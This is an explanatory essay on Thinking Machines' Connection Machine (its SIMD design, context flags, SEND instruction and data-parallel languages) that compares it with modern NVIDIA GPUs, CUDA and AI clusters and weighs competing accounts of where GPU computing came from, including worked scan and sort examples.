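# Thinking Machines Corporation's technical legacy for GPUs and AI hardware

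## The Connection Machine and how it was programmed

Thinking Machines Corporation was a computer company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded it in 1983 to build the Connection Machine, a computer he had been designing there. The company sold its first machine in 1986 and went bankrupt in 1994. The full-size version had 65,536 very small processors, which all executed the same instruction at the same moment, each on its own piece of data. Programmers call this data parallelism, as distinct from running many different tasks at once.

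Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images and now the main hardware for training and running AI models, also apply one instruction to many data items. Some people therefore see the GPU as a small Connection Machine, while others trace GPU computing to different sources. Comparing the designs can show whether the machines are alike, but a record of who borrowed what is needed to show whether one came from the other.

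### What Hillis wanted it for

In *The Connection Machine*, his doctoral thesis, Hillis (1985) asked why computers were slower than the brain at some tasks despite having faster hardware. A person could describe a Picasso painting of people and horses in one sentence, almost without effort, but Hillis thought the fastest computers would need days. The brain has roughly 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at most a thousand times a second, for a total of 10¹³ switching events a second. A large computer of the time had perhaps 10⁹ transistors, each able to switch 10⁹ times a second, for a total of 10¹⁸, so by this count it should have been a hundred thousand times faster than the brain.

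Part of the trouble, Hillis granted, was that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking. He blamed the rest on waste. Early computers had processors made of fast, expensive vacuum tubes and memories made of slow, cheap parts, so it made sense to separate the two and keep the tubes busy. By 1985 both were made of silicon, but designers still kept them apart. The processor took up two or three percent of the silicon and worked constantly, while the other 97 percent sat idle at any given instant. Adding memory worsened the ratio, because all the data still had to pass through the channel between memory and processor. Hillis's solution was to put a tiny processor beside every small piece of memory.

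Hillis used the brain as an existence proof that slow parts can suffice if enough of them work at once. This doesn't show whether the parts should share one stream of instructions.

Hillis's favourite application was the semantic network, an idea from the AI of the day that stores knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links. For example, "my apple" has an is-a link to "apple", which has a colour link to "red", so a program can infer that my apple is red. A realistic network would have hundreds of thousands of concepts and millions of links, and a serial computer could take hours to answer a commonsense question. Hillis wanted to give each concept its own processor and connect the processors in the same pattern as the links.

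Hillis illustrated the idea with a simpler problem, finding the shortest path between two points A and B in a graph. The algorithm labels A with 0 and every other point with infinity. At each step, every point except A replaces its label with one more than the smallest label among its neighbours, until B's label is finite. On a graph of 10,000 points with about a hundred links each, this takes about six steps if every point has its own processor. A conventional VAX-11/750 minicomputer needed about an hour for a test graph, though Hillis conceded that a good programmer would have written a faster serial version. He drew two requirements from the example. The number of processors must be proportional to the size of the problem, and software must be able to connect any processor to any other. The machine takes its name from the second requirement.

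### The CM-1 and the CM-2

*Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*, published in 1988 by Tucker and Robertson of Thinking Machines, dates the start of the design to 1980, at MIT's AI laboratory. With funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the company had a prototype with a quarter of the processors running by the end of 1984 and a full machine by November 1985. The first customers, MIT and the computer maker Perkin-Elmer, received their machines in the summer of 1986.

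Each processor in this first model, the CM-1, had 4,096 bits of memory and handled one bit at a time. In a single cycle it read two bits from memory and one from a flag (a one-bit register), computed two result bits, and stored one in memory and one in a flag. It therefore added two 32-bit numbers bit by bit, carrying from each position to the next, which took about 24 microseconds. That is slow for one processor, but all 65,536 working at once could do about two billion additions a second.

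The processors held no program. An ordinary computer called the front end, either a VAX or a Symbolics Lisp workstation, ran the program and handled its loops and subroutine calls. When an operation involved the parallel data, the front end sent an instruction to a sequencer, which broke it into bit-level steps and broadcast them to every processor.

Sixteen processors shared a chip with a router, a circuit that forwarded messages. The 4,096 chips formed a twelve-dimensional hypercube. Each chip had a twelve-digit binary number, and a wire joined any two chips whose numbers differed in exactly one digit. A message could therefore reach any chip in at most twelve hops, each correcting one digit. Thinking Machines' *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) gives the example of a message from chip 7 (binary 00111) to chip 22 (10110). Two digits differ, so the message takes two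 hops, through chip 6 or, if that wire is busy, chip 23. A separate grid joined each processor to its four nearest neighbours and was about six times faster than the router for regular patterns of communication. Hillis expected the router network to account for most of the machine's cost, wiring and power consumption.

The CM-2, introduced in April 1987, kept this architecture. It had sixteen times the memory per processor, a fast disk system and an optional accelerator for floating-point arithmetic, which scientists needed for calculations with fractional numbers. The accelerator had one arithmetic chip for every 32 processors, plus an interface chip that rearranged the data because the one-bit processors stored numbers in a layout the arithmetic chip could not read directly. It made floating-point work more than twenty times faster. Tucker and Robertson report over five billion operations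 a second when multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. In a full CM-2, 2,048 fairly conventional arithmetic chips did the numerical work that the original design had spread over 65,536 one-bit processors.

### The programming model

Programmers could ignore most of this. In *Data Parallel Algorithms* (1986), Hillis and his colleague Guy Steele, who had written the first implementation of the machine's Lisp, described the machine as they wanted people to think of it. In their model, the front end treats the processor array as memory that can also compute. The control structure is SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction stream drives many processors, each working on its own data.

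Every processor has a bit called the context flag, which determines whether the processor carries out the current instruction. To add two numbers in the odd-numbered processors only, the front end first has those processors set their flags and the even-numbered ones clear theirs. It then issues one ADD. Each odd-numbered processor adds one word of its memory into another, while the even-numbered ones do nothing. A few instructions ignore the flag, because otherwise a program could never switch a deselected processor back on.

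The front end therefore executes an if-then-else by issuing the "then" instructions with one set of processors selected and the "else" instructions with the rest selected. Each processor is idle during one of the two branches, and the total time is that of both branches combined.

The SEND instruction moves data between processors. Each selected processor supplies a value and an address, which specifies a destination processor and a location in its memory. All the messages travel at once. If several messages arrive at the same location, the instruction specifies whether the destination receives their sum, maximum, minimum, bitwise AND, bitwise OR, or just one of them, or whether the collision counts as an error. Because the addresses are ordinary data, a program can compute new communication patterns as it runs.

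Hillis and Steele count a SEND as one unit of time, the same as an addition, which understates how long it took. According to the CM-2's published figures, a SEND from all 65,536 processors took between 260 and 820 microseconds, depending on the pattern, and a 32-bit addition took about 26. Communication to arbitrary places therefore took about ten to thirty times as long as an addition.

Virtual processors let the same program run unchanged on a smaller machine, though more slowly, provided the data fit. The programmer asks for one processor per data item, and if the hardware has too few, each real processor divides its memory into regions and executes every instruction once per region. For about a million items (2²⁰) on a 65,536-processor CM-2, each real processor simulates sixteen virtual ones. Each virtual processor has a sixteenth of the real processor's memory and runs at about a sixteenth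 of its speed, often slightly faster because the sequencer decodes each instruction only once for all sixteen.

Hillis and Steele name earlier machines that also had many processors, local memories and a master controller that broadcast instructions, including the University of Illinois's ILLIAC IV, the Distributed Array Processor (DAP) of the British firm ICL and Goodyear's Massively Parallel Processor (MPP). They claim two features as distinctive, virtual processors and communication between any pair of processors. The older machines restricted messages to patterns fixed in the wiring, usually a grid or a tree. A later computer that has only a shared instruction stream and some means of switching processors off resembles the ILLIAC IV as much as the Connection Machine, so those features alone do not show that it descended from the Connection Machine.

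### Map, reduction and the languages

In his thesis Hillis also defined the machine through a programming language, Connection Machine Lisp, which adds two operators to ordinary Lisp. Alpha (α) turns a function on single values into one that acts on every element of a collection separately, which programmers now usually call a map. Beta (β) turns a function of two arguments into one that combines all the elements into a single value, which is a reduction. Two of his examples, with the results on the right:

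```
(α+ '{a→1 b→2} '{a→3 b→3})    {a→4 b→5}
(β+ '{A→1 B→2 C→3})           6
```

A program can combine the two to find the length of a vector, multiplying each element by itself (a map), adding up the products (a reduction) and taking the square root. Beta also has a more general form that sends values to several destinations and combines those that arrive at the same one. In the CM-2 manual's example, the values 125 for GM and 103 for Ford both go to "usa", where they add up to 228. This is the programmer's view of SEND with addition. Hillis described the correspondence with the hardware this way: "Processors are alpha, routers are beta."

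Hillis and Steele perform a reduction, such as summing a list, by adding in a tree, so that each addition doesn't have to wait for the previous total. To sum the eight numbers 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 11, 0 and 9, four processors first add neighbouring pairs, giving 5, 10, 16 and 9. Two processors then add those results in pairs, giving 15 and 25, and a last addition gives 40. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so summing 65,536 numbers takes sixteen steps, where a serial machine needs 65,535 additions. An optimised version took about 200 microseconds on the Connection Machine, or about 330 million useful additions a second. That is about a sixth of the CM-1's peak rate, because half the processors never add anything and most of the others soon fall idle. Hillis and Steele used the idle processors to compute a running total at every position, an operation called a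 scan, in the same number of steps.

Most customers wrote in extended versions of languages they already knew. Paris, short for "parallel instruction set", was the lowest level and had no loops or branches of its own; a program in C, Fortran or Lisp on the front end supplied them. \*Lisp stayed close to the hardware. C\* added parallel data to C, so that the familiar `+=`, applied to the salaries of all employees at once, performed a reduction. The company's Fortran, later named CM Fortran, used array features from a draft of the next Fortran standard, in which a whole array can stand where a single number used to. The CM-2 manual has this line:

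```
WHERE(A .GE. 0) A = SQRT(A)
```

It replaces each non-negative element of the array A with its square root and leaves the others unchanged. The programmer does not write a loop or mention processors. The compiler places one element in each processor, real or virtual, and the test in brackets sets the context flags.

Tucker and Robertson wrote that programmers adapted quickly and that most applications took less than a person-year. They worked for the vendor, but the claim is believable because programs in these languages run in the same order as serial ones, so the programmer never has to synchronise anything.

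### Why one instruction stream

Hillis first conceived the Connection Machine as MIMD (multiple instruction, multiple data), in which each processor follows its own instructions. He switched to SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) for reasons of cost. He argued that either kind of machine can imitate the other with at most a constant-factor slowdown, so the choice depends on which is faster for a given amount of hardware. A SIMD machine needs only one copy of most of its control circuitry, which leaves more hardware for processors. It also avoids the problem of keeping processors in step. However, processors stand idle whenever the program branches, and Hillis accepted that MIMD might do better where the branching is complicated and depends on the data.

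The size of the instructions was a major argument against MIMD. The prototype's instructions were 96 bits wide, though a single instruction might specify an operation on only one bit. If a million processors each fetched their own instructions, nearly a hundred million bits would have to cross the network in every cycle. Giving every processor a private copy of the program would avoid the traffic but take an extreme amount of memory. Hillis concluded that MIMD would be practical only with more compact and more powerful instructions, which would need a slower and more complicated processor.

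This argument depends on how much of the work goes into fetching instructions, and it holds for one-bit processors. When an instruction starts a 64-bit multiplication, fetching it is a small part of the work. Hillis and Steele had also separated the programming style from the hardware, noting that MIMD computers might even turn out to be the best way to run data-parallel programs.

### The CM-5

The company took that route in October 1991 with the CM-5, which had no one-bit processors. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and colleagues, 1992) describes a machine of 32 to 16,384 nodes. Each node had a SPARC microprocessor, the kind Sun Microsystems used in its workstations, 32 megabytes of memory, and vector units that could perform 128 million floating-point operations a second. Vector units are circuits that do arithmetic on whole rows of numbers.

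Leiserson and colleagues also replaced the hypercube with a fat-tree, a branching network with processors at the tips and links whose capacity increases towards the root. A hypercube's geometry dictates the capacity of each part of the network, whereas engineers can give each level of a fat-tree as much capacity as their budget and packaging allow. Another goal was to separate the processors from the routers, which had shared a chip in earlier models, making it hard to improve one without disturbing the other.

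A separate control network broadcast data, synchronised the nodes, and performed reductions and scans, jobs for which the old machine had relied on its shared instruction stream. Each node held a copy of the same program and a slice of the data, and ran independently until it had to communicate with the others.

*The Connection Machine CM-5 Technical Summary* (Thinking Machines, 1991) explained the change with a program that treats the boundary of a grid differently from its interior. A SIMD machine handles all the boundary elements and then all the interior ones. On the CM-5, each node took whichever branch its own data required, then waited for the others before the next statement. The source code was the same for both, and the company promised that existing CM-2 Fortran programs would need only recompiling. The CM-5 also supported message passing, in which the programmer writes out each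 exchange between processors by hand, so customers no longer had to use the data-parallel style.

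## The view that a GPU is a small Connection Machine

In August 2016, Hillis was interviewed by Tamiko Thiel, a former colleague who had been responsible for the product design of the CM-1 and CM-2. In *Danny Hillis interview*, Thiel (2016) suggested that the hardware and software experience from the CM-1 had flowed into GPUs. Hillis agreed, but he based this on a resemblance. GPUs have SIMD instructions, as do ordinary microprocessors with vector units, "so those are fundamentally little Connection Machines". He thought NVIDIA would probably acknowledge it. He added that GPUs had less of "the connection part", and more of the map part than of the reduce part.

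SIMD instructions alone are weak evidence that a GPU is a small Connection Machine, because almost any laptop processor has them. A more useful comparison is between the Connection Machine's context flag, virtual processors and SEND instruction and whatever does the same job on a GPU.

### How a CUDA program runs

NVIDIA's system for running general programs on its GPUs is CUDA, launched in 2006. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a CUDA program starts on the computer's ordinary processor, the CPU. The CPU copies data into the GPU's memory and launches a kernel, a function that the GPU runs once for each of many data items. Each of these runs is a thread. The kernel below replaces every non-negative number in an array with its square root, as the WHERE statement did in CM Fortran:

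```
__global__ void root(float *a, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n && a[i] >= 0) a[i] = sqrtf(a[i]);
}

root<<<256, 256>>>(a, 65536);
```

The last line launches a grid of 256 blocks with 256 threads each, 65,536 in total. Each thread computes its own number, `i`, from its block's position in the grid and its own position in the block, and uses `i` to pick its element of the array.

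The hardware assigns each block to one of the chip's streaming multiprocessors, each with its own arithmetic units, registers and fast memory. The multiprocessor splits the block into warps, which are groups of 32 threads that receive instructions together. The 65,536 threads make 2,048 warps.

The CPU is roughly like the Connection Machine's front end. But the front end had to issue every operation on the parallel data, whereas the CPU sends the GPU a whole kernel and can do other work while the GPU fetches the kernel's instructions itself.

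### Flags, virtual processors and messages

When the threads of a warp take different branches of an `if`, the warp executes each branch in turn and disables the threads that are not on it. NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Programming* explains that older chips did this with one program counter, which tracked the whole warp's place in the program, and a mask recording which threads were active. The mask does the same job as 32 context flags. Since the Volta generation of 2017, each thread has had its own program counter, so a thread on one branch can wait for data from a thread on the other. A warp still executes one common instruction at a time.

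GPU programmers work with the mask less directly than Connection Machine programmers worked with the flags. In Hillis and Steele's model, a program could save the flags in memory, restore them later, and combine two sets of selected processors with a one-bit AND or OR, which took about a microsecond. A CUDA programmer usually writes an `if`, and the compiler and hardware handle the masking.

The GPU's grid is the counterpart of the Connection Machine's virtual processors. A programmer can launch millions of blocks without knowing how many multiprocessors the chip has, and a bigger chip works through them faster. The Connection Machine, however, executed each instruction for all its virtual processors before going on to the next, so they advanced together and could exchange messages at any point. A GPU normally runs each block to completion and then starts another, in no guaranteed order.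 With some exceptions, a thread therefore can't wait for a result from another block, because that block may not have started.

Hillis's shortest-path algorithm shows the practical effect. Each step uses the labels that neighbouring points computed in the previous step. The Connection Machine ran this as one continuous program. A straightforward CUDA version launches a new kernel for every step, because the end of a kernel guarantees that all the threads' results are ready.

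GPUs have no SEND instruction, but any thread can write to any address in the GPU's main memory, and the program can compute the address as it runs. If several threads write to one location, a single value survives and NVIDIA does not define which, much like the SEND option that delivers one message and discards the others. For combining values, CUDA has atomic operations, which read a location, change it and write it back without interference from other threads. They include all five of SEND's ways of combining messages. The car makers' totals from the CM-2 manual would need one line in a kernel:

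```
atomicAdd(&total[country[i]], value[i]);
```

The threads for GM and Ford both add to the entry for the USA. When threads in the same warp add to the same location in main memory, the hardware performs the additions one after another, so the program slows down when many threads add to the same entry.

On this evidence, Hillis slightly overstated what GPUs lack when he said that they lacked the connection part. They can express nearly everything SEND could, but their threads communicate through memory rather than through a network of processors that send one another messages.

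### One item in 65,536

The two machines differ most when a program branches. Suppose each of 65,536 items needs 100 instructions, and one of them also takes a rare branch of 1,000 more.

On the Connection Machine, the front end issues all 1,100 instructions to every processor. One processor carries out the last 1,000 while the other 65,535 sit idle, so the rare branch makes the program eleven times as long. In their notation, Hillis and Steele assume that the "then" part of an `if` runs even when no processor is selected, because it might contain work for the front end.

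On the GPU, 2,047 warps finish after 100 instructions. The remaining warp continues for another 1,000 with 31 of its threads switched off. The branch adds these 1,000 instructions to the 204,800 the GPU would issue without it, an increase of about half a percent. If the next kernel needs all the results, it still has to wait for the slow warp, but the multiprocessors can do other available work in the meantime.

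This advantage depends on how the rare items are spread across warps. If each item takes the branch independently with probability *p*, the share of warps that must execute it is 1 − (1 − *p*)³². That share is 28 percent when one item in a hundred takes the branch and 97 percent when one in ten does. In the second case the GPU has little advantage over the Connection Machine, unless the programmer sorts the items so that similar ones share a warp. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* still lists long divergence within a warp among the main things to avoid.

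A GPU is many SIMD machines, each 32 items wide and following its own path through the program. The 32 threads in each group, called a warp, share every instruction fetch, so the GPU keeps most of the efficiency that led Hillis to choose SIMD. Because different warps can take different paths, it also avoids most of the idle time he accepted in return.

### Memory and matrix units

Hillis designed the Connection Machine to end the separation of processor and memory, but GPUs still keep the two separate. Most of a GPU's data sits in memory chips beside the processor, and a thread may wait hundreds of cycles for the data it needs.

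GPUs hide memory delays by holding many more threads than they can execute at once. A multiprocessor in NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre chips can hold 64 warps, or 2,048 threads, but has only 128 general arithmetic units, one for every sixteen threads. When a warp has to wait for memory, the scheduler issues an instruction from another. The switch takes no time because the registers of every warp stay on the chip. A CM-2 working on a million items also had sixteen virtual processors for each real one, but it had no long memory delays to hide, since each processor read its own memory in every cycle. yosefk's blog post *SIMD SIMT SMT parallelism in NVIDIA GPUs* places NVIDIA's design between vector processing and hardware multithreading, in which a processor runs instructions from several threads together. The Connection Machine had no comparable multithreading.

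NVIDIA lists 160 multiprocessors for the full Blackwell Ultra design. Lockwood also lists 160 for the related B200 chip, of which 148 are active. Only 32 are needed to hold 65,536 threads, one for each processor in a full-size Connection Machine. NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU has 224 multiprocessors.

Some of Hillis's arrangement survives inside the multiprocessor. Each multiprocessor in the Blackwell data-centre chips has 256 kilobytes of registers and up to 228 kilobytes of shared memory, through which the threads of a block can quickly exchange data. The registers of 160 multiprocessors add up to 40 megabytes, somewhat more than the 32 megabytes of memory in an entire CM-1. But GPU programmers load a piece of a much larger data set into this space, do as much as they can with it and write back the result, whereas on the Connection Machine the data stayed where it was.

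Matrix units, which now do most of the arithmetic in AI models, make GPUs even less like the Connection Machine. NVIDIA's version, the Tensor Core, was introduced with Volta and multiplies small matrices and adds up the results in a single instruction. Blackwell Ultra has four in each multiprocessor, for a total of 640, and Rubin has 896. Tensor Cores also weaken the idea that each thread handles its own item, because several threads cooperate on each matrix operation. The number of threads grew from eight on Volta to a whole warp on Ampere and then 128 on Hopper.

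The idea of such a unit goes back to the systolic array, a grid of cells that pass data to their neighbours on each clock cycle. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described it at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978, long before Leiserson worked on the CM-5's network. In one common version, each cell stores one number from the first matrix, while numbers from the second matrix move along the rows and partial sums move down the columns. On each cycle, a cell multiplies the arriving number by its stored one, adds the product to the arriving sum, and passes the number and the new sum on. A single read from memory therefore supplies a number to every cell in a row, and the cells need no addresses, context flags or individual instructions.

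Google built its first AI chip, the TPU, around a systolic array of 256 by 256 cells. The total, 65,536, is coincidentally the number of processors in a full Connection Machine. NVIDIA has published less about the wiring inside its Tensor Cores, so their link to systolic arrays is less certain.

In Connection Machine Lisp terms, a matrix multiplication is a map that forms the products, followed by a reduction that adds them. A matrix unit does both in one circuit. Hillis's remark that GPUs were better at mapping than at reducing was reasonable in 2016, but NVIDIA has since worked on reduction. Rubin's Tensor Cores process twice as much data per clock cycle along the dimension being summed. NVIDIA's *Compute Capabilities* also shows that Ampere and later generations have functions that combine values across a warp, which Volta lacked.

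### Whole arrays and single threads

Hillis also told Thiel that "in many ways the software is more primitive" than it had been at Thinking Machines, where a customer could compile a Fortran program to run on 10,000 processors. He said that ability had mostly disappeared, and he blamed the collapse of the supercomputer industry. He thought people had managed without such compilers because simpler methods such as MapReduce, Google's system for processing data across many computers, were good enough for much work.

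CUDA supports his claim. The CM Fortran statement operates on the whole array A in one line, whereas the CUDA kernel describes what one thread does to one element, and the programmer also has to choose a block size, number the threads and stop any that run past the end of the array. In C\*, a single `+=` added up everyone's salary, while a CUDA programmer has to call a library or write out how the threads combine their partial sums.

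Most AI researchers no longer work at this level. They write in libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, where operations again apply to whole arrays. The square-root example in JAX is:

```
a = jnp.where(a >= 0, jnp.sqrt(a), a)
```

This takes the square root of every element, including the negative ones, for which the result is meaningless. It then keeps the root only where the test holds.

In 2025 NVIDIA added a programming model between the two styles. The programmer writes code for a whole block of threads. The block loads rectangular pieces of an array, called tiles, and adds, multiplies or reduces each tile as a unit. The compiler decides how many threads to use and what each one does. Because the block follows a single path through the program, the programmer no longer has to think about divergence within a warp. This is close to the Connection Machine's single stream of instructions, but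 each block has its own stream, and the programmer still decides how to cut the array into tiles.

These similarities are poor evidence that GPUs descend from the Connection Machine. Hillis and Steele themselves pointed out that APL, an array language from the 1960s, already had reductions and scans, and that the draft Fortran standard included operations such as SUM and MAXVAL. Later designers could have taken the array style from either language.

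The complaint was largely fair in 2016. Google's TensorFlow, released in November 2015, offered array operations, but programmers generally had to divide the work among several chips themselves. The complaint is now out of date for array programs. A JAX user can write a program as if for one machine and state how to split the arrays among thousands of chips, and the compiler divides the arithmetic and inserts the communication. CM Fortran was not fully automatic either. It ran array statements in parallel but left loops over single elements to the front end, and it had its own directives for laying out arrays.

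Hillis still has a point about the lower levels. Engineers write many of the fastest kernels by hand because speed depends on careful use of shared memory and matrix units. NVIDIA also says that some algorithms still need control over individual threads. Thiel claims more broadly in *Connection Machines Legacy* that much knowledge of parallel programming faded after the company's end and is only slowly being rediscovered, but she does not name the lost techniques, so the claim is hard to check.

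### The CM-5 and GPU clusters

Hillis compared the CM-5 instead to the cloud, where a fast network joins racks of microprocessors. AI clusters combine his two comparisons, since their racks are full of GPUs. In a common training method, every GPU runs the same program on its own share of the data, as the nodes of a CM-5 did. The GPUs then add up their gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the model, and each needs the total before it can continue. This operation is called an all-reduce, a reduction whose result goes back to every participant.

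The CM-5 had a separate control network for operations such as reductions. Hillis said in 2016 that the cloud no longer had special hardware for reductions and just used the general network. That was a fair description of most cloud computing, but supercomputers such as IBM's Blue Gene machines had kept such hardware. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation Protocol (SHArP)*, a 2016 paper by Graham, Bureddy and colleagues at Mellanox, described a network switch from the company that added numbers in transit.

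The switches form a tree. Each one combines the data from all the computers or switches below it and sends a single result up. The switch at the top then sends the total back down. In a test on 128 computers, this cut the time for an eight-byte all-reduce from 6.01 to 2.83 microseconds.

The first version handled messages of only a few hundred bytes, but gradients can run to gigabytes. *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (Graham, Levi and colleagues, 2020) describes hardware that removed this limit by adding up long arrays packet by packet as they passed through the switch. It reached about 95 percent of the network's bandwidth and sped up a PyTorch application by as much as 18 percent. These are the manufacturer's own measurements, and the gain for a program depends on how much of its time it spends on reductions.

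NVIDIA bought Mellanox in 2020 and has extended the method, now spelled SHARP, to the switches that connect GPUs within a rack. NVIDIA says this halves the data transferred. It also says the switches in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs can perform 130 trillion operations a second for reductions and similar tasks. The switches let any GPU in the rack reach any other at the same speed, so the "connection part" that Hillis found missing on the chip exists between chips.

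Hillis's statement about reduction networks therefore no longer holds for AI clusters. However, SHARP is not a copy of the CM-5's control network, because it works inside the switches that carry ordinary data rather than in a separate network. Graham, Bureddy and colleagues cited machines from Quadrics, IBM and Cray in their review of earlier hardware for such operations. They mentioned the CM-5 only in their introduction, as an example of a parallel computer, and did not refer to its control network.

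## The view that GPU computing came from graphics and stream processing, and the case of scans

William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, and Pat Hanrahan, a graphics researcher at Stanford University, both helped create GPU computing. In *The Origins of GPU Computing* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2026), they argue that it came directly out of government-funded academic research on parallel computers, stream processing, shading languages and programmable graphics chips, and they do not mention Thinking Machines.

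### From the Cosmic Cube to CUDA

Their parallel computers include the Cosmic Cube, which the California Institute of Technology built in the early 1980s from 64 microprocessors, and the J-Machine, which Dally's group at MIT built about a decade later. Both were MIMD machines whose processors sent one another messages. They also include Pixel-Planes, a graphics machine from the University of North Carolina with a one-bit processor for every pixel on the screen. The 1986 version had 262,144 processors, all following one broadcast stream of instructions. It resembled the CM-1 more closely than any GPU does, but its designers arrived at this design while trying to draw polygons quickly.

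Shading languages supplied the programming style. A shader is a small program that computes something like the colour of one pixel, and the hardware runs it for every pixel. Hanrahan had worked on such a language at the film studio Pixar in the 1980s. By the early 2000s, video game chips could run very short shaders. Ian Buck, then Hanrahan's doctoral student, told The Next Platform, a news site about high-end computing, that these shaders had perhaps four or eight instructions but ran on a million pixels sixty times a second. Buck's group used them to multiply matrices by making the GPU treat the calculation as drawing a triangle. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, which Dally wrote in 2021 with Stephen Keckler and David Kirk, gives a similar account, in which scientists disguised their calculations as shaders and GPU makers then added hardware to suit them.

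Stream processing organises a computation as kernels that pass data to one another on the chip. Suppose two kernels run one after the other, each doing ten operations per item. If both read their input from memory and write their output back, they need four memory transfers for twenty operations. If the first passes its results to the second on the chip, they need two. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, called arithmetic intensity, doubles from five to ten. Dally's group at Stanford built a chip called Imagine on this principle, with eight clusters of arithmetic units that all executed the same instructions. The group also designed Merrimac, a supercomputer made of stream processors, but did not build it.

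Brook began as a programming language for Merrimac. Buck, in *Brook Specification v0.2*, described it as an extension of C that would combine data parallelism with arithmetic intensity. Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), in *Brook for GPUs*, then wrote a compiler that translated it for graphics chips. The square-root example looks roughly like this in Brook:

```
kernel void root(float a<>, out float r<>) {
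    r = a >= 0 ? sqrt(a) : a;
}
```

The angle brackets mark streams, and the GPU runs the function once for each element. CUDA kept the idea of a C function that runs once per item. It gave each thread a number and let threads write to any location, whereas a Brook kernel normally wrote each result to its matching place in the output stream. Buck took the work to NVIDIA in 2004. He said the CUDA team changed C as little as possible because potential users did not want to learn a new language.

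This is a strong case for descent, because the same people carried the ideas from one project to the next. But Dally and Hanrahan took part in much of the history they describe, and they acknowledge that their survey is incomplete. Their argument is also about academic research, so a company is easier to leave out, although the Connection Machine began at MIT and received government funding. Their omission of Thinking Machines is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence.

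They also credit Brook with merging stream processing and data-parallel programming. Hanrahan's slides in *Stream Programming Environments* list the Connection Machine languages C\* and \*Lisp among data-parallel languages, along with APL, Fortran 90 and others. A later slide lists the operations of a stream programming system, including map, reduce, scan, send, gather (reading from computed addresses) and scatter (writing to them). The slides show that the Stanford group knew about Thinking Machines' work, but they don't show which ideas came from it, since APL and Fortran 90 are on the same list.

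John Nickolls, one of CUDA's main architects, did have a background in massively parallel SIMD computers. He directed NVIDIA's architecture for GPU computing and, according to his published biography, had co-founded MasPar, which sold SIMD machines with up to 16,384 processors in competition with the Connection Machine. Nickolls may well have brought lessons from those machines to NVIDIA, but they would have come from a rival of Thinking Machines as much as from Hillis.

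### Two ways to compute a scan

The best-documented borrowing from the Connection Machine is a software method called the scan, which computes running totals. NVIDIA's researchers cited their sources, so readers can trace the method from paper to paper.

A scan looks like a serial job, because each total seems to need the one before it. In Hillis and Steele's method, every position first adds in the value one place to its left, then the value two places to its left, then four, and so on. If the positions are numbered from zero, position *k* takes part in round *j* only when *k* ≥ 2^(*j*−1), since otherwise it has nothing that far to its left. All the processors read their neighbours' old values before any of them stores a new one. For eight numbers:

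```
start                     3  1  7  0  4  1  6  3
add from 1 to the left    3  4  8  7  4  5  7  9    7 additions
add from 2 to the left    3  4 11 11 12 12 11 14    6 additions
add from 4 to the left    3  4 11 11 15 16 22 25    4 additions
```

This takes three rounds and 17 additions, whereas a serial loop needs seven additions, one after another. For 65,536 numbers, the method takes sixteen rounds and 983,041 additions, about fifteen times as many as the loop. On a Connection Machine with a processor for each number, the extra additions took no extra time, because processors that sit idle during a plain sum did them. Hillis and Steele could number the selected processors with a scan as quickly as they could count them with a sum.

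Guy Blelloch, who popularised the scan as a basic operation on the Connection Machine, used a method with far fewer additions. Its first half, the up-sweep, adds neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those sums, until the last position holds the total. The program then replaces this total with zero and begins the down-sweep, which works back through the same pairs in reverse order. At each step, the left member of a pair takes the right member's value, and the right member takes the sum of the two old values.

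```
start             3  1  7  0  4  1  6  3
up-sweep          3  4  7  7  4  5  6  9    4 additions
                  3  4  7 11  4  5  6 14    2 additions
                  3  4  7 11  4  5  6 25    1 addition
clear the last    3  4  7 11  4  5  6  0
down-sweep        3  4  7  0  4  5  6 11    1 addition
                  3  0  7  4  4 11  6 16    2 additions
                  0  3  4 11 11 15 16 22    4 additions
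```

The result is an exclusive scan, in which each position holds the sum of all the numbers before it. Adding each original number to the sum at its position gives the inclusive scan that Hillis and Steele's method produces.

Blelloch's method takes 14 additions for eight numbers. For 65,536 numbers, it takes 131,070, less than a seventh of Hillis and Steele's count, but it needs 32 steps instead of 16, so it would be slower on a machine with a processor for every number. A GPU has far fewer arithmetic units than that; NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 GTX, an early CUDA chip, had 128. If each did one addition per cycle, Hillis and Steele's additions would take about 7,680 cycles and Blelloch's about 1,024.

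### Sorting and segments

Scans are useful because they can tell each item where to go. Radix sort, which Hillis and Steele included in their article, orders numbers by one binary digit at a time, starting with the last. Blelloch called each pass a split, because it moves the items with a 0 in that digit to the front and those with a 1 to the back, without otherwise changing their order. The first pass on the same eight numbers looks like this:

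```
number                    3  1  7  0  4  1  6  3
1 if last digit is 0      0  0  0  1  1  0  1  0
exclusive scan            0  0  0  0  1  2  2  3
destination               3  4  5  0  1  6  2  7
after the move            0  4  6  3  1  7  1  3
```

The scan gives each even number's destination directly. For an odd number, the program subtracts the scan's value from the number's position, which gives the count of odd numbers before it, and then adds three, the total count of even numbers. For example, the last 1 is at position 5 with two even numbers before it, so it goes to position 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. On the Connection Machine, a SEND then moved every item at once. Two more passes, on the second and third digits, put the numbers in order: 0 1 1 3 3 4 6 7.

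A segmented scan computes separate running totals for several stretches of an array in one operation. For example, the segments [3 1] [7 0 4] [1 6] [3] become [3 4] [7 7 11] [1 7] [3]. The program flags the first item of each segment. When it adds two partial sums, it ignores the left-hand one if the right-hand one already contains the start of a segment.

Segmented scans help when pieces of work have very different lengths. A sparse matrix, for example, stores only its non-zero entries, and one row may have three while another has thousands. If each GPU thread handles a row, the threads with short rows must wait for those with long ones. With a segmented scan, each thread handles the same number of entries, wherever the rows begin and end.

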